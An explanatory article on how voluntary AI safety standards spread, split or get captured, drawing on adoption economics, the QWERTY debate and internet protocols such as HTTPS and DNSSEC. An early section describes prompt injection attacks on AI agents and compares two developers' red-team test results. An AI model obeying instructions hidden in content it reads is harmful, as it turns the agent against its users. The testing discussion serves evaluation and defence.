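# How voluntary technical standards for AI safety get adopted, fragmented or captured

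## What a voluntary AI safety standard is

A voluntary technical standard for AI safety is a published specification that AI developers, testers and buyers agree to follow although no law requires them to. It may specify the format of a safety-test record, how to run a test, the steps a company takes to manage risk, or what a developer publishes about a new model. Engineers have used similar documents since the nineteenth century, first for things like screw threads and much later for internet protocols. The earliest standards specific to AI date from shortly before 2020, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025). Makers of the most capable models still largely choose for themselves which safety tests to run and how to report them.

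### Two test reports from September 2026

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do what the attacker wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model on September 1, describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released on September 3, instead reports the defender's success rate against prompt injection, which was 99.79%.

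That means OpenAI's model failed 0.21% of the time, about one forty-fourth of Anthropic's rate. The tests had little in common, so the two figures are a poor basis for choosing between the models. The security company Gray Swan built the attacker for Anthropic's test and trained it on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. OpenAI used its own attacker, GPT-Red, which it also uses to train its models to resist attacks.

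The two models' ranking reversed on a shared benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers and the UK and US government institutes for AI testing.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own test | Attacker succeeds in 9.26% of attempts | Defender succeeds 99.79% of the time |
| Shared benchmark: attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 8.5% |
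| Attacks in the shared benchmark | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| Safeguards during the shared benchmark | General filters on, injection defences off | On |

Even the shared figures do not match perfectly, as the last two rows show. Anthropic's extra defences would probably have lowered its rate further, so the ranking of the two models on these attacks looks sound, but the size of the gap is less certain.

The mismatch was worse in June 2026, when VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four laboratories had published about prompt injection. Anthropic tested four settings and reported the share of attacks that succeeded, which was 31.5% in a web browser before safeguards. OpenAI tested one setting against known attacks and reported a robustness score of 0.963. Google published no figure, and Meta tested its separate filtering software instead of a model.

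A shared standard would settle, before anyone ran the test, whose successes to count, how many attempts to allow, which safeguards to leave on and what to record. Good records help catch mistakes. Gray Swan found an error in results it had supplied for earlier Anthropic cards. Testers had labelled some runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without an extended reasoning step, but a changed default in Anthropic's software had switched that step on. A record that took the setting from the software instead of the tester's label would have shown the mistake.

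Fixed tests become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two older injection tests on which recent models score near the maximum. Anthropic warned that a model may resist known attacks on a fixed list but still be vulnerable to new ones. Gray Swan runs new attack competitions and updates its benchmark to keep the test hard, but this makes scores from different editions difficult to compare.

### Basic terms

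In the broad sense, a *standard* is a published specification that independent parties agree to follow, whoever wrote it. The ICC prefers a narrower sense, in which standards come only from voluntary organisations with rules for reaching agreement among many interests. The broad sense suits AI safety better because much of what developers borrow from one another began in a single company or research group. A *standards body* is an organisation with a set procedure for writing and revising standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols.

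A *schema* is a standard that fixes the fields and meanings of a record. A schema for prompt injection results might require the number of attempts and define an attempt as one complete run of the agent. Prose definitions like this leave gaps. If the agent crashes halfway and starts again, one laboratory may count one attempt and another may count two. A *reference implementation* is working code that others copy or test against to see what a standard means in practice. It closes such gaps because the code has to count one way or the other. *Conformity assessment* is checking, by the developer or an outsider, that a product or organisation meets a standard.

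### Four kinds of AI safety standard

Some standards specify a format for recording results, such as Every Eval Ever, a current community schema for the results of AI tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a layer on top of that schema that scores how fully developers have documented each test, and it warns that developers may pass off a high score as proof of rigorous testing. A common format also does not make the tests themselves alike. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) used public evidence to place ten models on seven common scales, but it had to estimate 13 of the 70 entries and cautions that the rescaling did not make the underlying test procedures equivalent.

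A test method specifies how to obtain a result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted test-method guidelines for automated benchmarks. The procedure has a large influence on the score. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and concluded that their scores depend on how the tester runs them and are not fixed properties of a model. A shared method can also be too narrow. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) makes this objection to the CAISI draft, arguing that testers who reach the model only through its programming interface and record only accuracy will miss how the product people use searches, cites sources and declines to answer.

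A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, for example how it assesses and reduces the risks of its AI systems. In a column for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Ashley Casovan distinguishes these standards from those that set targets for the AI system itself. In principle, a company certified to a management standard could release a model that fails against half of all injection attacks, provided it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures.

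Finally, a standard may specify what developers should disclose. STREAM (ChemBio), which Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 and which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites, covers what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. A developer can follow such a standard and still run a poor test, but the standard makes the test's flaws harder to hide.

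### Pledges and standards

A standard gives outsiders something to test its adopters against, whereas a pledge states what its signatories intend to do. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on November 10, is a pledge. Nine heads of state or government signed it the day before, including those of France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not among the listed signatories.

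The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format", but they specified no format, test, threshold or date. Anthropic and OpenAI could each keep the layout they used in September and claim that it met the commitment. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models' operations. An inspector could check that these mechanisms exist, but there is no agreed rule for how fast a shutdown must work or who may order one.

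Pledges can still lead to standards. The Paris signatories want common technical standards and evaluation tools to support their framework, and they see a role for an existing international network on AI measurement in making test results comparable. An earlier pledge has already moved partway toward a standard. The G7 governments adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and companies can now use a framework run by the OECD to report how they follow it, as the ICC describes.

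When no standard follows a pledge, outsiders have to choose their own criteria for judging how companies carry it out. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, several developers published policies on how they would handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve of these policies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The grades are informative, but other graders using different weights could rank the companies differently.

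### Who writes standards

Formal bodies, including ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE, work by consensus under published rules, which makes them slow. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been writing standards for the EU's AI Act since the European Commission asked them to in May 2023. Industry consortia bring companies together around one problem. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, for example, writes specifications for recording where digital media came from. Open-source foundations such as the Linux Foundation maintain code and specifications that anyone may use. Government agencies also write standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Single companies do too. Anthropic wrote the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models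 to outside tools.

These organisations have produced many standards. Casovan counts 420 relevant ones in a Canadian database and more than 500 in a British one, though many are older documents on privacy, data or cybersecurity that also apply to AI. Developers have not agreed on which to use.

*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) argues that private standards have generally turned out better than government ones, because users can choose among them and technical experts can revise them as the technology changes. The older studies Yoo cites as evidence are about compatibility in broadcasting and the spread of high-technology products, where buyers notice at once if their equipment is incompatible. A safety failure may instead harm people who never bought the product, and buyers have less reason to consider those people when choosing between standards. Yoo partly answers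 this worry by pointing out that the company selling the final product bears most of the liability. Yoo concedes that voluntary standard-setting is open to races to the bottom and industry capture, but argues that government has the same weaknesses.

### How "voluntary" weakens

Standards that begin as voluntary can become hard to avoid, and large buyers are often the first to require them. VentureBeat advised companies buying AI agents to require in their requests for proposals that the vendor had tested the model against an attacker that adapts, and that someone outside the vendor had tried to break it. A developer that wants the contract then has little choice but to comply. The ICC also urges governments to cite existing standards in their own purchasing instead of each setting unique requirements.

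Courts can have a similar effect, because a judge or jury in a negligence case may treat an industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. This weakens the position of a developer that ignored the standard. Following common practice does not fully protect a developer, however. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although most of the trade did not supply them.

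Legislation does the most to give voluntary standards force. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Yoo cites both laws and points out that an assessment needs some standard to measure against. Neither law spells out the tests, so any method that regulators come to accept gains force that its writers could not give it. The AI Act makes this link explicit in its rules on high-risk systems. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and officially published, is legally presumed to comply.

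### From draft to reliance

A standard passes through several stages before anyone depends on it. An imaginary schema for prompt injection results, for example, would begin as a *draft* that its authors publish for comment, as CAISI did with its benchmark guidelines. *Implementation* comes when someone writes software that can produce or read records in that format. With *deployment*, laboratories install the software in their own testing systems, and with *use*, they fill in records and publish them. *Reliance* begins when someone else bases a decision on those records and would lose something if the records stopped or changed their meaning. A hospital might use them to choose a model, or a regulator to decide whether to accept a report.

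Figures from one stage of adoption are a poor guide to the next. Thousands of people may download the software while only a handful of laboratories publish anything with it. The stages also do not always come in order. EU legislators made the AI Act rely on harmonised standards before the European standards bodies had finished writing them, and the Commission later proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems.

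A standard on this path may achieve *adoption*, in which enough independent parties follow it that others come to rely on it. It may instead undergo *splitting*. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI might publish incompatible schemas that each win followers, which would leave buyers in the same position as in September. Or it may suffer *capture*, in which one party or bloc controls the standard and uses it against its stated purpose. For example, a developer that controlled the list of attacks in a shared injection test could leave out the ones that defeat its own model. Adoption and capture often occur together, since there is little reason to capture a standard that nobody uses.

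## Network effects and critical mass

A developer usually gains more from following a standard when more developers follow it. If a laboratory publishes its prompt injection results in a new schema, readers can compare them with other laboratories' results only if those laboratories use the schema too. Economists call this a *network effect*, and since the 1980s they have used it to explain why some useful standards never catch on.

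### Direct and indirect effects

A network effect is direct when users gain from reaching one another. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, give the example of the telephone, where each new subscriber is one more person the others can call. An indirect effect comes through goods or services used with the product. The more people own a certain kind of computer, the more programs developers write for it, which makes the computer more worth buying. Repair services can have the same effect. Foreign carmakers at first lost sales because buyers knew their service networks were thin.

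A schema for safety tests could have both direct and indirect network effects. Laboratories that use it can read each other's records without translating them. As records accumulate, programmers have more reason to write software that checks them, and auditors have more reason to learn the format. The network consists of all compatible users, so two telephone companies whose lines connect form one network, and a free converter between two log formats would join their users in the same way.

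### A model of adoption

Suppose a developer adopts a standard if

s + w × x ≥ k

Here s is what the developer gains even if nobody else uses the standard, such as tidier internal records; x is the share of developers already using it, from 0 to 1; w is the extra gain if everyone uses it; and k is the cost of adopting. Katz and Shapiro describe a buyer in almost the same way, as someone who will pay a personal valuation plus an amount that grows with the expected size of the network. In their model that amount levels off as the network grows. Here the extra gain rises in a straight line with x, to keep the arithmetic simple.

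Suppose s, a developer's benefit from adopting the standard alone, is spread evenly from 0 to 8 across developers, and w, the added benefit when everyone adopts, is 12. At a cost of 10, nobody adopts alone, because nobody's s is above 8. If half of developers use the standard, the network is worth 6 to each developer, so adopting is worthwhile for anyone whose s is at least 4. That is half of developers, so adoption stays at 50%.

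If only 40% use the standard, the network is worth 4.8, so only developers with an s of 5.2 or more want to stay, and they make up 35% of the total. The share then drops to 27.5%, 16% and zero. If 60% use it at the start, the share grows to 65%, 72.5%, 84% and then 100%. The *critical mass*, the share above which adoption grows by itself and below which it falls, is therefore 50%.

At a cost of 9, the critical mass is 25%. At a cost of 7, the standard needs no critical mass, because the 12.5% of developers with an s of at least 7 adopt it even if nobody else has. Their adoption makes the standard worth 1.5 more to the others, which raises the share of adopters to 31%. The same effect then raises it to 59% and 100%. Engineers use the term *incremental deployability* for a standard's usefulness to early adopters before others have adopted it.

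| Cost (k) | Share that adopts with no other users | Critical mass | Result if 30% adopt at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | Falls to zero |
| 9 | 0% | 25% | Climbs to everyone |
| 7 | 12.5% | None needed | Climbs to everyone |

A small cut in cost can therefore achieve more than a lot of persuasion. Suppose the cost is 10 and a campaign persuades 45% of developers to sign up out of goodwill. As they reconsider, the share drops to 42.5%, then 39%, 33%, 25%, 12% and zero. If free software also cuts the cost to 9, the share instead rises from 45% to 55%, 70%, 92.5% and 100%. The sharpest change comes at a cost of 8, the highest stand-alone benefit that any developer has. Without a campaign, nobody signs up at a cost of 8.1, but at 7.9 the 1.25% with the highest benefit do, and everyone else eventually follows.

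The size of this advantage depends on the numbers, which are invented. In general, the critical mass is (k − 8) / (w − 8), where k is the cost of the standard. If w is 12, each one-point cut in cost lowers the critical mass by 25 percentage points. If w is 28, a standard that costs 10 has a critical mass of only 10% of developers, and a one-point cut lowers that to 5%. Cost matters most when the network effect is only a little stronger than the differences between developers.

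### Excess inertia, expectations and lock-in

When the cost is 10 and nobody has adopted, every developer would gain at least 2 points if all of them adopted together, and the average developer would gain 6, but no one adopts alone. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner used the term *excess inertia* for cases like this, where users stay with an old standard even though all would gain by switching.

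In a 1985 model, Farrell and Saloner had firms decide in turn whether to leave an old standard. If every firm knows that all of them prefer the new one, they all switch. The last firm would follow the rest, so the firm before it can safely move, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. When firms are unsure of each other's preferences, a firm that mildly favours the new standard will follow others but will not risk going first, and if every firm is in that position, none of them switches. Talking beforehand solves this problem if they all prefer the new standard, which is a good argument for committees and joint pledges.

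In Farrell and Saloner's 1986 model, users arrive over time. Because a switch takes years, the earliest movers bear most of the temporary incompatibility, which can also cause excess inertia. The opposite, excess momentum, can occur when newcomers rush to a new standard and strand people who invested in the old one. In the model, announcing a product early can also decide which product wins, because some buyers will wait for it. A standards body that announces a safety schema two years before finishing it might slow the adoption of a format that already works.

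Katz and Shapiro showed that customers' expectations can determine which firm dominates a market. In their model, firms sell products that may not work together, and customers choose before they know how large each network will be. A firm can charge A + v − z, where A is what the keenest customer would pay for a product that nobody else uses, v is the value customers place on the firm's expected network, and z is the total number of units that all firms sell. If customers expect one firm to dominate, its v is high, so it can charge more and sell more, which makes the expectation come true. Once the leader's network is worth at least A to each customer, a rival expected to have no users cannot make a profitable sale. Different expectations could have made the rival dominant or let both survive. When all the products are compatible, only one outcome is possible, and every firm sells the same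 amount.

By the same logic, persuasion can also work in the adoption model by changing what developers expect each other to do. If every developer firmly expected all the others to adopt at a cost of 10, each would gain by adopting, and their expectations would prove correct. A campaign can work this way without lowering the cost, but it has to convince nearly everyone at about the same time.

Brian Arthur's 1983 working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which became a much-cited article in 1989, models two technologies competing for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose half of the newcomers prefer format A by 3 points, half prefer format B by 3 points, and each earlier user adds 1 point to a format's value. Newcomers follow their own preferences until one format leads by four users. That lead outweighs a 3-point preference, so everyone afterward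 picks the leading format. Random arrivals eventually produce such a lead, after 16 newcomers on average, and each format is equally likely to get it. A run of early A supporters can therefore shut out B even if B would have become the better format with wide use. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo this *lock-in*.

These models tend to end with a single winner. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, point out that real markets often do not. For many years American mobile phones did not work in Europe, and web browsers still support dozens of audio and video formats. One reason is that people may care about being compatible with only some other users, as an American who never travels cares little about European networks. Another is that companies may benefit if their own version wins, which calls for a different model.

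### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard is a well-known example of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses its history to show how early accidents can settle a standard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys by trial and error to stop the metal typebars from jamming, and the gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873. The United States had only about 5,000 of the machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold typewriters without typebars, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

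David put this down to touch typing, which teachers developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but trained typists could not easily switch layouts. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since typists could take the new skill to another job. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had designed as evidence that the industry had settled on the wrong layout. The Navy found that the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

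*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. It and *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describe flaws in a Navy study that appeared to favour Dvorak. In that study, 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak keyboards, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, also reportedly ran the experiment.

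Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak keyboards needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. Further training then helped them less than it helped ten matched typists who stayed with QWERTY. Reason's article also describes a demonstration in February 1889 at which Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a rival keyboard. Frank McGurrin, the best-known QWERTY typist, had won a five-minute contest six months earlier at 95.8 words a minute. Speeds from separate events don't show which keyboard was faster, but they undermine the idea that QWERTY won because it had the only skilled typist.

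Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, defended David's argument with Liebowitz and Margolis's own evidence. Three studies they cited had found Dvorak typists faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and Kay argued that an advantage of that size should win in ordinary competition unless something blocks the switch. The need to retrain is a plausible obstacle. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist needs roughly 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to recover the time. An employer whose typists left sooner would lose money.

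Kay also found that QWERTY was close to the best available answer to the jamming problem in 1873. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, similarly concluded that each variant of the keyboard suited its own users' needs well. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied to the critics that their interpretation of lock-in was of limited use to historians and could mislead policymakers.

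Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence on typing speed. Dvorak's advantage looks small at most, so QWERTY is a weak example of a market stuck with a bad standard. It still fits the theory, because lock-in protects a standard only while the gain from switching is smaller than the cost. Railways show the mechanism more clearly. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another, and established lines were reluctant to change unless their neighbours did too.

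### Who pays for safety disclosure, and who gains

In the adoption model, the developer who pays to adopt a standard also benefits from it, as a telephone subscriber does. This assumption fails for safety reporting, because buyers, auditors and regulators gain most from comparable reports, while the developer pays for the tests and paperwork and may reveal a weakness.

Suppose that only a third of the 12 points reaches the developer, perhaps through customers who value comparable reports, and readers get the other 8. The developer now adopts if s + 4x ≥ k. At a cost of 7, everyone adopted before. Now the same 12.5% adopt first, but they add only 0.5 to the benefit for the others, so the share rises to 19%, then 22%, and settles at 25%. Even if a campaign persuaded 60% of developers to report, the share would fall to 42.5%, then 34%, and eventually return to 25%. There is no longer a critical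 mass because the network benefit of 4 is smaller than the spread of 8 in developers' stand-alone benefits.

Adoption falls to zero at a cost of 8, and revealing a weakness could easily raise the cost by that last point. In September 2026 OpenAI's model resisted nearly every prompt injection in the company's own test but did worse than Anthropic's on the shared benchmark. A developer that expects to come last on a shared benchmark has a good reason to avoid it. The adoption model's assumption that everyone faces the same cost therefore fails too. Developers with the worst results lose the most by reporting them, so published reports will tend to come from developers with better results.

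One reply is that staying silent can also harm a laboratory. If nine of ten laboratories publish a result, buyers may suspect that the tenth is hiding something, and it would do better to publish any score except the worst. Because this suspicion grows as more laboratories report, it would restore some of the missing network effect. The pressure works only if buyers notice that a report is missing and can switch to a competitor. Google still published no prompt injection figure in June 2026, so any such pressure had not been strong enough to change this by then.

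Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the problem as a failure of coordination. A laboratory that accepts outside checks on its safety claims bears the burden alone while its competitors move faster. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the work of keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with human intentions, none cited an independent check of its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations, which takes an author only a few paragraphs. The pattern fits the idea that disclosure spreads only when it takes little effort, although Navaie alone coded the papers, and ten is a very small sample.

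This is worse than a coordination failure, in which nobody wants to leave once everyone has joined. With a network benefit of 4 and a cost of 7, three developers in eight would do better to stop reporting even if all the others continued. A joint promise such as the Paris Declaration can solve a coordination failure, but here it would leave some signatories with a reason to do as little as they could get away with. They would not have to quit openly, because a developer can usually adopt a standard in part, filling in the fields that make it look good and leaving the others vague.

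The model also assumes many small developers, but only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models. If there are four, one company is a critical mass of 25%. That makes a standard easier to start, but also easier for one company to stop. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with strong reputations or large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while weaker firms tend to favour it. A developer that buyers already trust may likewise prefer safety reports that can't be compared between companies.

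Navaie proposes remedies that change what each developer gains or loses. Conferences could reject safety papers that lack independent verification, and funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets to pay outside teams to challenge prominent claims. Buyers and regulators could ask for the same evidence. In the model, when reporting has a cost of 7 points, a reward of 3 points, such as access to a contract, is enough to make half of the developers report at once, and the rest follow. Readers gain 8 points per developer when everyone reports, so they could provide the reward and still benefit. But anyone can read a published report for free, so each buyer would prefer that another buyer require it.

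## Why some internet protocols spread and others stalled

Internet engineers have worked with voluntary standards for decades. The IETF publishes specifications in documents called RFCs, and network operators, software makers and website owners decide whether to adopt each specification. Many protocols never spread far. Researchers can measure how many people use each protocol, so adoption records cover twenty or thirty years, far longer than any AI safety standard has existed.

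### The Internet Architecture Board's study

Thaler and Aboba wrote *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218, 2008) for the Internet Architecture Board, the committee that gives the IETF long-range technical direction. They looked for patterns in eight protocol histories and counted a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and was widely deployed.

Thaler and Aboba consider a protocol to have failed if it has no mainstream implementation, no deployment or no use. Every new protocol starts out with none of the three, so they would wait five to ten years before judging one. The underlying cause of failure, in their view, is that somebody whose help the protocol needs, such as a router maker, gains too little from providing it.

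"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) lists seven basic factors in early success. The two most important are meeting a real need at a reasonable cost and benefiting early adopters before the rest of the internet joins in (incremental deployability). Free code, a public specification and freedom from patents and fees help when rival protocols are otherwise similar. An open process for maintaining the protocol and a good technical design make little difference at the start, though they may matter later.

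"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) found that protocols succeed most easily when the organisations that have to do the work also gain the most. Multicast between networks did not meet this condition. It lets a sender transmit one copy of a video stream, which routers along the way duplicate for each viewer. Every router on the path had to support it, but the main benefit went to the makers of video applications. Many network operators also charged by the amount of data sent, so multicast would have cut their income. The industry mostly kept sending each viewer a separate copy.

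A protocol can also spread despite doing its job badly. WEP, the encryption method used by early Wi-Fi networks, had serious flaws, but it became common because each network owner could switch it on alone and there was no alternative. A safety standard could spread despite the same problem, since the features that help it spread have little to do with whether it protects anyone.

Thaler and Aboba compare IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that much of the internet still uses, with IPX, a rival from the software company Novell. They consider IPX's initial design arguably better. Neither protocol could be deployed incrementally, but networks then had so few computers that everyone could switch on the same day. IPX had no open code, whereas the US defence research agency ARPA paid for an implementation of IPv4 in BSD, a version of the Unix operating system, and others could freely reuse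 the code.

Free code is a plausible reason IPv4 beat IPX, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect, because IPv4 also had an open specification, an open maintenance process and no restrictions on use, and IPX had none of these. The study's comparison of RADIUS and TACACS+, two protocols for checking network logins, has the same weakness. TACACS+ was better designed in most respects, but its code and specification came out later than those of RADIUS. In both pairs, the protocol that outsiders could build on first won. A reference implementation may therefore help a standard spread as well as clarify what it means.

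### HTTPS

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The site needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust, confirming who controls the site's name. Before 2015, getting one usually meant a complicated manual process and often a fee, and many people saw no need for it, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025). About 39% of page loads used HTTPS at the time.

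Let's Encrypt, a project of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issued its first public certificate in September 2015. Its certificates are free, and software can request and renew them automatically. Its initial funders were the browser maker Mozilla, the digital rights group EFF, the technology companies Cisco and Akamai, and the certificate company IdenTrust. IdenTrust also vouched for Let's Encrypt with its own trusted key, so most existing browsers accepted the new certificates from the first day. According to ISRG (2025), the service could not have launched without this endorsement.

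Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016. By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, partly because Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites and online shops, had built it into their services. In Firefox, the share of page loads using HTTPS rose from under 30% to about 80% in roughly five years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome's share climbed from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has changed little since. Using data from the network company Cloudflare, TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of requests by people and 87.8% of requests by bots use HTTPS.

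Browser makers also pushed sites to adopt HTTPS. Chrome began warning users in 2018 that sites without HTTPS were "Not Secure", and its address bar began using HTTPS by default in 2021, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome 154, due a year later, would ask all users for permission before their first visit to a public site without HTTPS.

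It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed to the rise. HTTPS use had been growing for three years before the 2018 label, so the label did not start the growth, although site owners may have switched early because they expected the label. Josh Aas, who runs ISRG, does not credit Let's Encrypt with all of the growth. The best evidence that cost mattered comes from pages on companies' internal networks, which free certificates do not reach. These pages have no unique public name, so issuers cannot easily verify them. In 2025, 84% of Chrome page visits on Linux used HTTPS, compared with almost 97% for public sites alone. But internal pages are also less exposed to attack, so their owners have less reason to adopt HTTPS.

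Browsers already supported HTTPS, so even an early adopter could protect its visitors the day it installed a certificate, without waiting for anyone else. The site's owner did the work but the visitors gained most, the same mismatch that holds back safety reporting. Let's Encrypt's sponsors reduced the owner's cost almost to nothing, and browser makers then put sites that refused to adopt HTTPS at a disadvantage.

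### DNSSEC

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An attacker who forges an answer can send users to the wrong server. DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign its records so that forgeries can be detected, but the signature is useful only if other parties cooperate. The registry that runs the level above, such as .org, must publish a fingerprint of the owner's key, which the owner usually submits through a registrar, a company that sells domain names. The user's resolver, a server that looks up names and often belongs to the internet provider, must then check the signature.

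The top levels of the domain name system adopted DNSSEC quickly. The root zone has been signed since 2010, according to Verisign, which runs .com. *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports that 1,354 of the 1,464 top-level zones (92%) were signed by 2023, but only 4.3% of the names under .com were. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that about 7% of domains worldwide had a working signature chain in 2025, and 36% of users had resolvers that checked signatures.

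DNSSEC protects a lookup only when the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks the signature. In 2023, Geoff Huston of APNIC estimated that about 35% of users had resolvers that check signatures and that only about 3% of lookups reaching Cloudflare were for signed names. He multiplied the two to estimate that DNSSEC was in use for about 1% of lookups, according to SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled*. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the share of lookups for signed domains had grown to 10.36% at Cloudflare's public resolver, but the full chain of checks covered just 0.54%.

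A domain owner who signs early therefore protects only some users, and a mistake with the keys makes the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. A provider that turns on checking faces a similar trade-off, because its customers lose access to misconfigured sites and gain protection only on the few signed names. When APNIC (2025) reviewed the data in March 2025, some providers had been checking signatures for more than a decade, but others were turning the checks off. The spread of HTTPS has probably further weakened the case for signing and checking, since a browser will usually detect when a forged address leads to a server without the right certificate.

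Domain owners must also maintain DNSSEC after setting it up. *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (CircleID, 2026), by Ramil Mastiyev, describes how they must replace their keys periodically and coordinate the most delicate replacement with the registrar or registry. Registrars have often made this harder. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) cites an older survey in which only 11 of the 20 largest registrars supported DNSSEC, and three of those accepted the key information by insecure email.

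Mastiyev checked 905 domains in August 2026 and found DNSSEC signatures on 33.8% of government domains outside the US signing mandate, 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. Money and expertise don't easily explain why the government domains ranked above the cloud companies'. Mastiyev argues that DNSSEC survives where maintaining it is somebody's job. Mastiyev chose the organisations, so the sample is weak evidence about domains in general.

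DNSSEC could be automated, much as Let's Encrypt automated web certificates. Software can already publish a new key for the registry to pick up automatically, and the registries for Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, among others, support this. Registries for generic endings such as .com need approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. The .com registry has 159.4 million names, 42% of the world's total. During 2026 the IETF published operating guidelines to answer ICANN's concerns, but ICANN had not approved automation when Mastiyev wrote in August.

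The Dutch registry SIDN reports DNSSEC signatures on 62% of .nl names, so low adoption is not inherent in the protocol. *ss2DNS* (2024), which proposes a different way to secure DNS, credits incentive schemes with increasing DNSSEC adoption and suggests similar payments to infrastructure providers. A registry can pay registrars for work that benefits other people, which an individual domain owner has no reason to pay for.

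### IPv6

IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Its successor, IPv6, allows vastly more, and the IETF published its first specification in December 1995. But a computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. A network that adopted IPv6 early had to keep running IPv4 to reach the rest of the internet, so it paid for two systems and could reach almost nothing new.

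*Network Technology Adoption* (Guérin, 2018) traces how internet providers, websites and equipment makers all put off IPv6. Internet providers saw no reason to upgrade while IPv4 addresses were plentiful. Websites had no IPv6 visitors to serve, and equipment makers had few customers asking for good IPv6 products. In 2009 only 515 of roughly 23,000 networks on the public internet announced IPv6 addresses. Barely 40% of the websites that offered IPv6 were as quick to reach over it as over IPv4, so early users often got worse service.

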